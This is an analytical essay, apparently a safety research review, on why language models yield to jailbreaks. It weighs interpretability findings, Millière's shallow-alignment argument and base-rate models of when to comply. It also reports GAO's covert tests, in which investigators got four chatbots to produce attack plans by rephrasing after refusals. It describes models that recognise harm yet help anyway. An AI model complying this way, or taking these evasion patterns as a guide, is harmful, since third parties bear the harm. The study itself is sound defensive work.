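Other jailbreaks have no obvious counterpart in everyday use. Some contain strings of characters that look like nonsense to people but make a model more likely to comply. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a third category, lack of robustness, to Wei and colleagues' two. In these cases, refusal training covers the kind of request but includes too few examples of it, so small changes to the prompt can stop the model from refusing. Ordinary users don't benefit when a meaningless string or an encoding has this effect.

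The string may still rely on a useful capacity. Deng and colleagues class such strings with the attacks that exploit a model's drive to continue. Other work, cited in the Transformer Circuits Thread study, found that adversarial prompts can draw important attention heads away from the harmful words. On the first account, the string exposes a flaw and the model's ordinary tendency towards coherence completes the jailbreak. On the second, the string keeps the model from detecting what the request is about. The categories therefore apply more easily to the steps of an attack than to a whole attack, as the disguised request to Claude 3.5 Haiku also showed.

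Judging the capacities separately makes little sense if all jailbreaks work in the same way. Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found some evidence that they do. They extracted a direction in a model's activations from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make other classes less effective, which they think may point to similar internal mechanisms. But every successful jailbreak has to prevent a refusal, so the direction could reflect that shared result rather than a shared mechanism. Anthropic's researchers think different jailbreaks probably use different mechanisms, and Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, describe the mechanisms as still poorly understood.

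The evidence supports different verdicts on the five capacities:

| Capacity | Helps in ordinary use? | Do attacks work through it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Yes | Probably, judging by outputs | Good case for a useful capacity turned to harm |
| Learning from examples | Yes | Probably | Useful, but one small model lost most of the weakness and kept the capacity |
| Playing a role | Yes, with some harm to vulnerable users | Yes, at least partly, in three open models | Shared mechanism; cost of protection to role-play unmeasured |
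| Believing what users say about themselves | Very likely, but unmeasured | Unclear | Plausible but unproven |
| Continuing coherently | Yes | Yes, in part, in the few cases traced | Explains why a model carries on, but not why it failed to recognise the request |

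## The argument that yielding to a jailbreak is a failure

A model can be at fault for yielding to a jailbreak even if the jailbreak exploits a useful capacity. A nurse's readiness to help is valuable, but we would still blame a nurse who handed over a dangerous drug because someone asked nicely. Millière (2025), in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, argues that chat models fail in a similar way. His argument has five steps:

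1. Developers train chat models to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. These norms can conflict, and the most effective jailbreaks exploit the conflicts.
3. People can notice such a conflict and think about which norm matters more in the case at hand.
4. Preference training gives models only shallow dispositions, and the one that a prompt activates most strongly determines the response.
5. Models trained to reason before they answer still have this problem.

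He concludes that models lack the capacity to weigh norms, and that more training of the same kind won't provide it. The first step of his argument is uncontroversial, but the others are open to question.

### Conflicts between norms

Norms conflict, in Millière's sense, when an agent can't do everything they require. Helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness when the help is dangerous. Honesty conflicts with harmlessness when accurate information is dangerous, and with helpfulness when a user would rather hear agreement than the truth.

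Some attacks make a model sacrifice harmlessness for helpfulness, and others make harmlessness seem irrelevant. Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives covers much the same attacks, but Millière adds that the model ought to have weighed these norms against each other.

Millière argues that some successful attacks tell plausible stories, and that the conflict would remain even if those stories were true, because the answer would be just as dangerous. He is responding to the objection that the model simply fell for an absurd story. Models can also recognise many of the absurd stories as odd when asked about them directly. If Millière is right, Thorstad's defence doesn't cover these attacks.

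Millière gives examples to support the claim that such attacks are the most effective, but he doesn't compare success rates. He also accepts that some jailbreaks work in other ways, such as by disguising the request. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, began to answer a disguised request before it had identified what the request was about, so it had no conflict to resolve. His argument therefore applies to only some jailbreaks.

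### Whether people do better

Millière's account of good reasoning comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who distinguished duties that carry some weight from what a person ought to do all things considered. For example, keeping a promise is a duty, but a person ought to break one if doing so can prevent a serious accident. Psychologists who divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation hold that deliberation can detect such conflicts and override the intuitive response.

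People often fall for similar tricks. Fraudsters get employees to give away confidential information by posing as colleagues with an urgent problem, so that the employees' duty to help conflicts with their duty to follow security rules. Such tricks work better on people who are busy or stressed. They also rely on respect for authority, and appeals to authority made models more compliant in Meincke and colleagues' trials.

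Millière replies that people fall for these tricks when something prevents them from deliberating, and that training makes them more resistant. He thinks people are far more resilient than models, but he gives no figures for how often each falls for the same attacks. A fair comparison would also need to account for the number of attempts. An employee who has refused a suspicious caller will be warier of the next call, but an attacker can keep starting new conversations with a chat model, which may remember nothing of the earlier ones.

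His conclusion depends less on the comparison with people than it first appears to. He wants models to resist manipulation better than people do, just as we want self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers. Fatigue or haste might excuse a deceived employee, but neither applies to a model.

### How deep refusal training goes

Millière calls preference training shallow because it makes dangerous abilities harder to reach without removing them, and because it teaches the model how to respond to particular kinds of prompt instead of how to weigh norms.

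Part of his evidence comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared the chat versions of two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base versions, trained only to predict text. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began about 96% of its replies with one of a few stock refusal phrases, and the Gemma chat model began about 97% that way.

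The researchers then gave the base models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. Without those words, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. With the most effective opening, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had no refusal training, but they had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfil it. A developer could therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to begin with a refusal.

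To find out whether the chat models had learned this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the two versions' predictions at each token, using a measure called the KL divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) × log[*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)]

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability the chat model gives a token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the probability the base model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two models make the same predictions, *D* is zero. If there are only two possible tokens, and the chat model gives them 90% and 10% while the base model gives them 10% and 90%, *D* is about 1.76, using natural logarithms. In both pairs of models, *D* was much larger for the first few tokens of an answer than for later ones. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the beginning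 got longer.

Training explains this pattern well. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are few chances to correct what the model would do after a bad start. A refusal that depends on its first few words is therefore plausibly an adaptation to refusal training, which becomes a mismatch when an attacker gets the model past those words. Millière is right that it is shallow, but a shallow behavior can still be an adaptation.

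The depth of a model's refusals depends a good deal on how developers train it. Qi and colleagues deepened refusals by training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models harder to attack. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard form of preference training. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale with the staged method and 3.3 with the standard one.

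Recent work also casts doubt on the idea that training can teach only narrow habits. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained two models on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, affordability for one model and pro-American values for the other. It then trained both models identically on the preferences themselves, and each generalised in line with the reasons in its documents. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was among its most effective methods. This supports Millière's complaint about demonstrations but gives more hope for training. Neither finding was about jailbreaks, so we don't know how far the benefit extends to them.

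### Recognising harm and helping anyway

If a model internally represents a request as harmful and still helps, it is harder to blame the failure on the attacker's deception. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in models from the Llama and Qwen families.

The researchers recorded the models' activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At each point, harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. They then looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

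At the end of the user's request, the activations for the mistakes lay closer to the cluster that matched their content, so a harmful request that the model would go on to accept was still represented as harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, the activations lay closer to the cluster that matched the model's response.

Zhao and colleagues used the gaps between clusters to define two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, according to the team's conference slides, the cosine between the directions was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. But pushing the activations along either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions represented different things.

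The researchers therefore devised a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. For example, they told a model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. The model said "No". When they pushed the activations in the harmfulness direction, the answer became "Certainly". When they pushed in the refusal direction, it generally stayed "No".

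A reader of the researchers' forum post about the study pointed out that "No" is not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words of refusal. That could explain the answer about the cake without showing that the model's assessment of harm had stayed the same. In a more telling case from the slides, the request was dangerous and the correct answer was "Certainly", but pushing in the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If this direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The two directions therefore seem distinct, even if "refusal" here means little more than a tendency to use certain words.

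Jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal overall, but some kinds left the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector and tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded by persuasion. In Qwen2, it classified 75% of them correctly, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to screen prompts, classified 17.8% correctly. Qwen2 therefore contained the information needed to recognise these requests as harmful, even though it complied with them.

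This is the best evidence that some jailbreaks make a model err by its own standards. Knowingly doing harm doesn't by itself show an error, because someone who doesn't care about the harm can do it without reasoning badly. But a chat model usually refuses requests that it represents as harmful. When a prompt's wording makes it comply with such a request, the model is being inconsistent in a way that its assessment of the request can't explain.

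*HARC* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, reports that some classes of jailbreak suppress the model's refusal signal while others suppress its harmfulness signal. In the second case the model has been misled about the request, as Thorstad's defence requires. But *HARC* also reports that models recognise harmful content while they are writing it, even if they failed to recognise the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, although they show up well only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. A model that was excusably misled by the request may therefore have less excuse for continuing as its reply gets longer.

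The gap between recognising harm and refusing doesn't seem necessary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*LLM-VA*, 2026) found a similar separation in 12 models and changed the weights so that a model's tendency to answer depended on its assessment of safety. Their method scored 11.45% higher than the best alternative on a combined measure of how well models answered safe requests and refused harmful ones, and the models kept about 96% of their usefulness. The Microsoft researchers also linked the two signals and reported better resistance to attack without more over-refusal. These results suggest that the separation is a by-product of training.

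Two directions are still a simplification. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* found that one dominant direction and several smaller ones jointly controlled refusals in Llama 3 8B.

### Models that reason before they answer

Writing out intermediate steps before answering might help a reasoning model notice and resolve conflicts between norms. Millière tested DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, and found that it sometimes raised a safety concern in its reasoning and then complied anyway. He was more hopeful about o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason about written safety rules. This training reduced both harmful answers and over-refusals, but o1 still failed to resist 28% of attacks in a test of the most effective jailbreaks.

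For Millière, real deliberation means detecting a conflict between norms, judging how much each matters in the context, resolving the conflict on principle, and acting on the result. Recent studies have found problems at several of these stages.

Harmful requests are harder to detect when a model has to infer what is being asked. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on 520 harmful requests, each presented either word for word or as fragments that the model had to combine. Models responded safely to 95% to 100% of the explicit requests on average, depending on how much other text surrounded them. When the requests were fragmented, with no surrounding text, the average was 52% to 60%, depending on the type of inference needed. Models showed this pattern whether or not they had special training in reasoning.

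Models that respond safely may not have deliberated much. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined models' reasoning on 1,000 harmful prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. Most of the leading models stayed safe, and their reasoning rarely explored anything harmful. The paper compares this reasoning to a "rubber-stamp". When the reasoning turned harmful, the final answer usually became less safe too. The safe answers are evidence against Millière's view that reasoning models remain easy to manipulate. But his worry about deliberation still applies, since a model that seldom corrects a bad line of thought isn't deliberating much.

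Sometimes a model appears to reach the right conclusion and then fails to act on it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's activations, at each point in its reasoning, whether it would refuse. The predicted tendency to refuse dropped sharply around the tokens that close the reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes this pattern as common in poorly aligned reasoning models, which identify the harm correctly and seem set to refuse for most of their reasoning. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes failures in which a model recognises a serious risk in its reasoning, finds no excuse for the user, and still gives a harmful answer with a warning attached. This looks like the disconnect Millière described, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation that produced its answer.

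Training in reasoning can even create the problem. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after harmless training on mathematics or code, models reasoned themselves into helping with requests they could still recognise as harmful. The researchers' internal measure of how harmful the requests seemed to the models fell as the models reasoned. A little training in safety reasoning largely fixed this without weakening their other reasoning.

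Millière is therefore right that general skill in reasoning doesn't guarantee good judgement about norms. His stronger claim, that reasoning models haven't overcome the weakness, rests on models from 2024 and early 2025. Since then, developers have trained models specifically to handle conflicts. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-5-Mini, which then behaved unsafely much less often. Models still fail sometimes, but these failures no longer show that they have only shallow dispositions.

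### Refusals that change with the wording

A model that weighs the norms well should make the same decision when a request is reworded but its purpose and risk stay the same. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tested this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* on requests they classed as harmless. They took 2,000 requests from existing tests of over-refusal, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept about 10,000 prompts in all.

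For every prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts it had accepted. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones, using its representations of the words and the probabilities it gave them. They counted a refusal as severely confused if the average score was at least 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Llama 2 13B refused 62.2% of the prompts, and 50.1% of those refusals were severely confused.

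The contrast between Mistral and Qwen is smaller than it looks, because their average scores of 0.737 and 0.670 happened to fall on either side of the cut-off. The score also doesn't directly count how often a model accepts one wording of a request and refuses another. A paraphrase could qualify with a similarity of only 0.60, where 1 means identical, and the researchers kept prompts that automatic safety checks rated as borderline. Some refusals may therefore have been due to real differences between prompts.

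A follower of Gigerenzer could also defend some dependence on wording. If people who mean harm tend to use certain words, those words are a cue, and a model that refuses when they appear is using a simple rule much like take-the-best. The rule would sometimes reject a harmless request, but every heuristic sometimes errs. This defence needs evidence that the words separate harmful requests from harmless ones, because without that evidence a refusal that depends on phrasing is just a framing effect.

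### A missing check

Trusting the input could be a sound shortcut and still cause trouble if nothing checks whether a particular input deserves trust. *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) defends a similar view, borrowed from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler. He holds that people use the information they are given quite accurately but pay little attention to where it came from or whether it is valid. For example, asking witnesses whether they saw a stop sign can lead them to remember one that wasn't there.

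Scholten and colleagues regard language models as "rational agents in the ecological sense", because their outputs closely follow their training text and the prompt. On this view, a biased output may come from accurate learning from a biased sample, but models lack metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Metacognition consists of monitoring, which represents whatever bears on an output's reliability, and control, which uses those representations to change the output.

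They describe five symptoms of this lack. They consider it well documented that models neglect the validity of sources, give extra weight to repeated claims, and neglect base rates. They consider the other two symptoms mostly predictions, namely that models favour what is popular and confuse what is true of a group with what is true of its members. Base rates are more complicated than they suggest, since McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied heavily on how common an answer was when it decoded ciphers.

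The paper is mainly about stereotypes and misinformation, but the neglect of sources readily applies to jailbreaks too. A model that believes a user's false story would be treating it like most of what people tell it. Relying on users could be reasonable overall, but the model would be defective because it has no process for checking whether this user is an exception. Thorstad would then be right that the model used its information sensibly, and Millière would be right that something is missing.

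Scholten and colleagues go too far when they say that models have no monitoring. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal looks like a form of it, and in the jailbreaks that leave this signal strong, the failure is in control. Training on text prediction also gives some reward for tracking sources, because the same sentence would continue differently on a conspiracy forum than in an encyclopaedia, but it doesn't reward models for distrusting the forum.

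The proposed remedy is a hidden record that the model would update before each reply and use in writing it. The record would note what the user has assumed, what evidence supports the draft answer, and how it might be going wrong. The proposal is untested, and it resembles what reasoning models already do. Those models' tendency to refuse drops sharply at the end of their reasoning, which suggests that writing down a concern isn't enough unless training also makes the answer depend on it.

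The ecological view can explain why such a check would be missing. If almost everything a model read in training could safely be taken at face value, checking would rarely have improved its score, and training would have done little to reinforce it. Failing to question a convincing lie would then be a mismatch between the model's training and its current situation, provided the model had no sign that anything was wrong. This explanation would not excuse a model that registered the harm and helped anyway, because that model had the warning it needed.

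## What changes when some users are adversaries

Even a few dishonest users can make it worthwhile for a model to check what people tell it, because those users choose what the model sees.

The ecological school judges a heuristic by how often it succeeds on the cases that occur in its environment. Take-the-best chose correctly 71% of the time on new data, but nobody had picked those cases to defeat it. An opponent who knew the rule and could choose the questions would pick only from the 29% it gets wrong, so it would fail every time. Regression, which was right 68% of the time, would do just as badly against an opponent who knew how it worked. Average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how any method performs when someone is searching for its failures.

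### Benign and hostile environments

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes between benign and hostile environments for heuristics. Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (2021) explains that a benign environment has cues that a heuristic can use, and nobody adjusts their behaviour to exploit people who rely on the heuristic. A hostile environment has few usable cues, or misleading ones. An environment can also turn hostile when other agents, such as advertisers, learn which cues people rely on and arrange those cues to their own advantage. The recommended response is to override the quick judgement with slower, deliberate thought.

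By this definition a public chat model works in a hostile environment, even if nearly all of its conversations are the same as they would be in a benign one. How suspicious the model should be depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage they can do, so a developer can't judge it from the label.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a related objection to the ecological school in 2003, arguing that simple rules go wrong where other agents compete and respond. "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another," he wrote. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, reply that simple heuristics may be indispensable in such settings, because opponents are hard to predict and simple rules tend to hold up well under high uncertainty. Game theory's standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone,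 but playing it is only sure to be optimal if the opponent plays it too.

Their evidence comes from a computer tournament that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig ran in 2020. It compared 10 strategies in 969 environments, which differed in the number of possible actions, how far the players' interests conflicted, and how many payoffs were hidden. One simple strategy, Level-1, is to treat the opponent as acting at random and pick the action with the highest average payoff. Another, MaxMin, is to pick the action whose worst possible payoff is highest.

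Suppose one action yields 10 or 0, depending on what the opponent does, and another always yields 4. Level-1 picks the first because its average is 5, which is sensible if the player has no idea what the opponent will do. But an opponent who knows the rule and wants the player to lose will make sure the first action yields 0. Against that opponent, MaxMin does better because it picks the action that always yields 4.

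The tournament scored each strategy against its worst-case opponent, the measure closest to a jailbreak. But the players met only once in each game, payoffs were drawn at random, and even in the competitive environments their interests were only partly opposed (a correlation of −0.5). Someone attacking a chat model can study it, try again after each failure, and tell others what worked. The tournament is therefore better evidence about hard-to-predict opponents than about those who have had time to learn the rule.

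### Birds that accept cuckoo eggs

Biologists have studied a case where falling for a trick can be the best policy. A female common cuckoo lays one egg in another bird's nest, and soon after hatching, the chick throws out the host's own eggs and young. The host could save its brood by removing the cuckoo's egg, but that egg often looks like its own. Reed warblers find it especially difficult to tell the eggs apart because their own vary within a clutch. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* explains that a warbler with too strict a rule for recognising eggs will throw out some of its own, and one with too lax a rule will accept any cuckoo egg.

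Whether a warbler benefits from rejecting a suspicious egg depends on how common cuckoo eggs are. Suppose that a warbler that tries to reject loses one of its own young, on average, if there is no cuckoo egg in the nest, and saves three if there is. If *q* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting is better on average when 3*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 25%. Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996) estimated that the threshold is between 19% and 41% of nests for real reed warblers facing cuckoo eggs that resemble their own. Below the threshold, a warbler does better on average by accepting, although some warblers will then raise a cuckoo.

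Reed warblers also seem to adjust to the risk. Across four British sites, they rejected model eggs more often where there were more signs of cuckoos.

Acceptance isn't necessarily a good compromise, though. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* describes two explanations biologists have proposed for why birds accept some cuckoo eggs. The harm from being tricked may balance the harm from mistakenly rejecting their own eggs, or the species may not have evolved the habit of rejecting yet.

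The same two explanations could apply when an attack on a chat model succeeds. Resisting the attack might make the model too unhelpful to honest users, or training might not have taught it to resist yet. For many-shot jailbreaking, Ackerman and Panickssery's results favour the second explanation, at least in one small model, because that model lost most of the weakness and could still learn from harmless examples.

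A frog that snaps at a pellet and a warbler that accepts a cuckoo egg are both harmed by their own mistakes. A jailbreak, however, mostly harms third parties, and that harm affects the model's training only if developers build it into the data or the rewards.

### When helping is worth the risk

A similar calculation applies to a chat model that can't tell honest users from malicious ones. Let *p* be the base rate, meaning the share of requests of a given kind that come from people who mean harm. Let *B* be the benefit of helping an honest user and *H* the harm of helping a malicious one, and count refusing as zero. The average value of helping is then (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*, so the model should comply when

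(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*

Dividing both sides by *pB* shows that complying is better than refusing only when *H*/*B* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *B* is 1 and *p* is 1 in 10,000, *H* must be below 9,999. If attackers then concentrate on one form of request and raise *p* for that form to 1 in 100, *H* must be below 99. A request of that form with an *H* of 500 was worth answering before and no longer is, even though its wording and the danger of the answer haven't changed.

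*B* and *H* should include only what the answer adds beyond what the user could get elsewhere. *H* should also account for the chance that a malicious user never acts on the answer. The rule assumes that benefits and harms can be measured on one scale and that only the average matters. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes, or who objects to trading the safety of third parties for the convenience of users, would set the limit lower.

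A model can also partly comply. Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000, and a detailed answer has a *B* of 1 and an *H* of 500, for an average value of about 0.50. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous details might have a *B* of 0.8 and an *H* of 10, for an average value of about 0.79. The general answer is therefore better, even though the detailed one passes the test for compliance.

Evidence about the user changes the limit on *H*/*B*. If a feature is *R* times as common in malicious requests as in honest ones, seeing it multiplies the odds of malice by *R* and so divides the limit by *R*. But attackers can change *R*. Suppose that 10% of the honest people who ask a certain medical question say they are nurses, and that at first only 1% of attackers do. The claim then raises the limit from 9,999 to 99,990. Once attackers learn that the claim works, 90% of them might make it. It is now nine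 times as common among attackers as among honest users, and the limit falls to 1,111. A model that had learned the value of the claim from the earlier requests would still treat it as evidence of honesty, even though it had become evidence of malice.

The base rate therefore depends partly on the model's own policy. If a model answers a certain form of request too readily, attackers will start to use that form. A developer who measures *p* before they do may conclude that a lenient policy is safe, but that policy can then attract the attackers who make it unsafe. This is a serious problem for the simple form of the ecological defence, which judges a heuristic by how well it fits a fixed environment. The defence can still apply in a hostile environment, but only if the heuristic does well after attackers have responded to it.

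Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, recommends similar reasoning. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which response would be best across all of them. Anthropic considers some tasks so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one person in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the help to hurt others. By the rule above, refusing at one in a million makes sense if the harm is at least 999,999 times the benefit. Anthropic would allow other tasks even if most of the people asking had bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large. If 60% of them meant harm, the rule would still favor helping as long as *H* was less than two thirds of *B*.

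The content of a message changes which people Claude should imagine sending it. In one of the constitution's examples, Claude should help a person who asks how to reset the password to an online bank account, but not a person who asks how to reset the password to their grandmother's account so that they can steal her money, which few honest people would ask.

This exercise gives some protection against lies, because the model considers everyone who would tell the same story, including the liars, and doesn't have to decide whether to believe a particular user. But it also has to estimate how many of them are lying, which it can't determine from a single conversation.

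### What repetition does

Attackers can also try again. An attack that works 1% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^200). To keep the chance of any success in 200 attempts to 1%, a developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 20,000.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts are independent, and that nobody stops the attacker. It also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, but someone who needs a model's help may not be able to tell correct instructions from wrong ones.

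Real attacks can succeed more or less often than these assumptions imply. If a model always answers 1% of harmful requests and never answers the rest, repeating a refused request achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 87%. Suspending accounts can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If every failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a permanent ban, an attacker who keeps going until banned succeeds only about 17% of the time, assuming they can't open another account.

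Random refusal is a bad compromise when attackers can repeat their requests. If there are 9,999 honest users who each ask once and one attacker who asks up to 200 times, a model that refuses at random 99% of the time helps only about 100 of the honest users but has an 87% chance of helping the attacker. If the benefit of helping each honest user, *B*, is 1, this policy does more harm than good once the harm from helping the attacker, *H*, passes about 115. Always helping is better than random refusal if *H* is below 9,999, and always refusing is better if *H* is above that, so random refusal is never the best of the three.

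It also matters whether we count users or requests. In this example, 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, but if the attacker makes all 200 attempts, about 2% of the requests are malicious. Applying the rule to each request separately would count the same harm up to 200 times, even though a second copy of the same instructions adds little harm. It is safer to compare whole policies by how many honest users they help and how often a persistent attacker gets through.

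### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested what persistent users could get from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used chatbots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, describes two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and didn't publish the assignments.

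In less than 12 hours each, all four platforms gave information that someone could use in an attack, including specific targets and methods. Three also suggested when to carry it out. Every platform's safeguards responded by denying requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO checked the results through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them sufficient to plan and carry out an attack.

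According to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A determined attacker could have found the same information without a chatbot, so *H* is smaller than the full harm of an attack. *H* may still be very large, because saving weeks of work could let people carry out an attack when they would otherwise have given up.

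Each chatbot was tested only once, so the results show that these failures were possible but aren't enough to estimate a success rate or rank the companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) also reports that all four companies said they had improved their products since the tests.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, says that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and started with prepared prompts from published sources. When these failed on all four platforms, the investigators improvised follow-up prompts based on the chatbots' answers. Because they could learn from each refusal, their attempts were not independent trials with a fixed chance of success.

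OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is about 0.9%, close to the 1% in the calculation above, and GAO still got a viable plan. The figure is a share of responses rather than of attempts to get forbidden help, and some responses may have been to harmless questions, so it isn't an attack success rate. One of the companies, which FedScoop doesn't name, told GAO that of more than 300 prompts, about a third led to benign answers, a third to refusals, and a third to redirections towards something less harmful.

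### Indistinguishable requests and ignored evidence

The GAO investigators could have succeeded because their requests looked just like those of honest users, or because the chatbots ignored signs of dishonesty. A presumption of honesty could justify complying in the first case but not in the second. GAO withheld the prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders can't classify each failure, but the published details give some indication of which explanation applies.

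Some of the requests were probably indistinguishable from honest ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote to GAO that a determined tester can sometimes obtain harmful content "by misrepresenting the purpose of a request". A person planning an attack also needs ordinary facts about places and dates, as tourists and event organisers do. A model that refused all such questions would be useless to many people, and each answer adds little to the danger.

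Being unable to tell malicious users from honest ones is a weaker excuse when a model explains how to build a bomb. If answering a malicious user does 10 million times as much harm as answering an honest one does good, the model should refuse even if only one request in a million is malicious. A convincing story then matters little, because some of the people who tell it will be lying. Giving the instructions is an error about the stakes, even if nothing suggested that this user was lying.

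A model that treats the message after a refusal as a fresh request also ignores evidence of malice. This evidence was available, since every platform's safeguards had responded at some point. Honest people also meet refusals and rephrase, but they may do so less often. Suppose that a model refuses 80% of attackers at least once but only 2% of honest users asking about the same subject. One refusal then multiplies the odds of an attack by 40 and lowers the limit on *H* from 9,999 to about 250.

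Some of this evidence came too late, however. Brinsa reports that the one account suspension came after testing ended. Two other companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after the tests, and GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. A model can't use a warning from an earlier conversation if the company's system doesn't pass it on. In that case, the fault lies more in the system around the model than in the model's reasoning.

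Sometimes requests are evidence of harmful intent only in combination. Questions about a public event, a location and a material may each be innocent, but few honest people ask all three in a way that suggests they are planning something destructive. OpenAI's count of three bad responses would miss this kind of failure if its reviewers judged each answer separately. GAO, by contrast, judged what the investigators had at the end.

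Kevin Walsh of GAO told an interviewer that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology", according to FedScoop. That is true of reading an honest-looking user's mind, but tests suggest that chatbots can detect some signs of intent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots in late 2025 by posing as 13-year-olds in 18 scenarios. Particle.news' *New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks* reports that eight of the ten typically helped, and that about 75% of responses offered actionable help. Claude consistently detected the growing risk and tried to steer the users away from violence, so the chatbots that helped probably missed evidence that was in the conversation.

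SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to paying account holders in the United States. It treats them as less risky than free or foreign users, says Brinsa, citing FedScoop. This could be a good use of base rates if paying customers are less often malicious. But GAO's investigators had bought subscriptions, and an attacker who knows about the policy can do the same. A paid subscription is worth using as a cue only if its price or the checks that come with it deter many more attackers than honest users.

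### Measuring how much traffic is malicious

The rule for compliance needs a value for *p*, and good measurements are hard to find. GAO's tests don't supply one, because its investigators wrote all the prompts. The tests also show why malicious prompts are hard to count. An attacker's conversation can include many questions that an honest person might ask, and whether those are malicious depends on the attacker's plans, which the company usually can't see.

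A company could run a detector over its traffic and count what it flags, but that count can be badly wrong when malicious requests are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and the detector catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. It would flag about 11 of every 10,000 requests, and only about one of those would be malicious. The count would make attacks look about eleven times as common as they are. Reviewing the flagged requests by hand would correct much of this error, but it wouldn't find the attacks that the detector missed. Those are most likely to be the ones that look like honest requests, which matter most for judging whether the model was right to trust the user.

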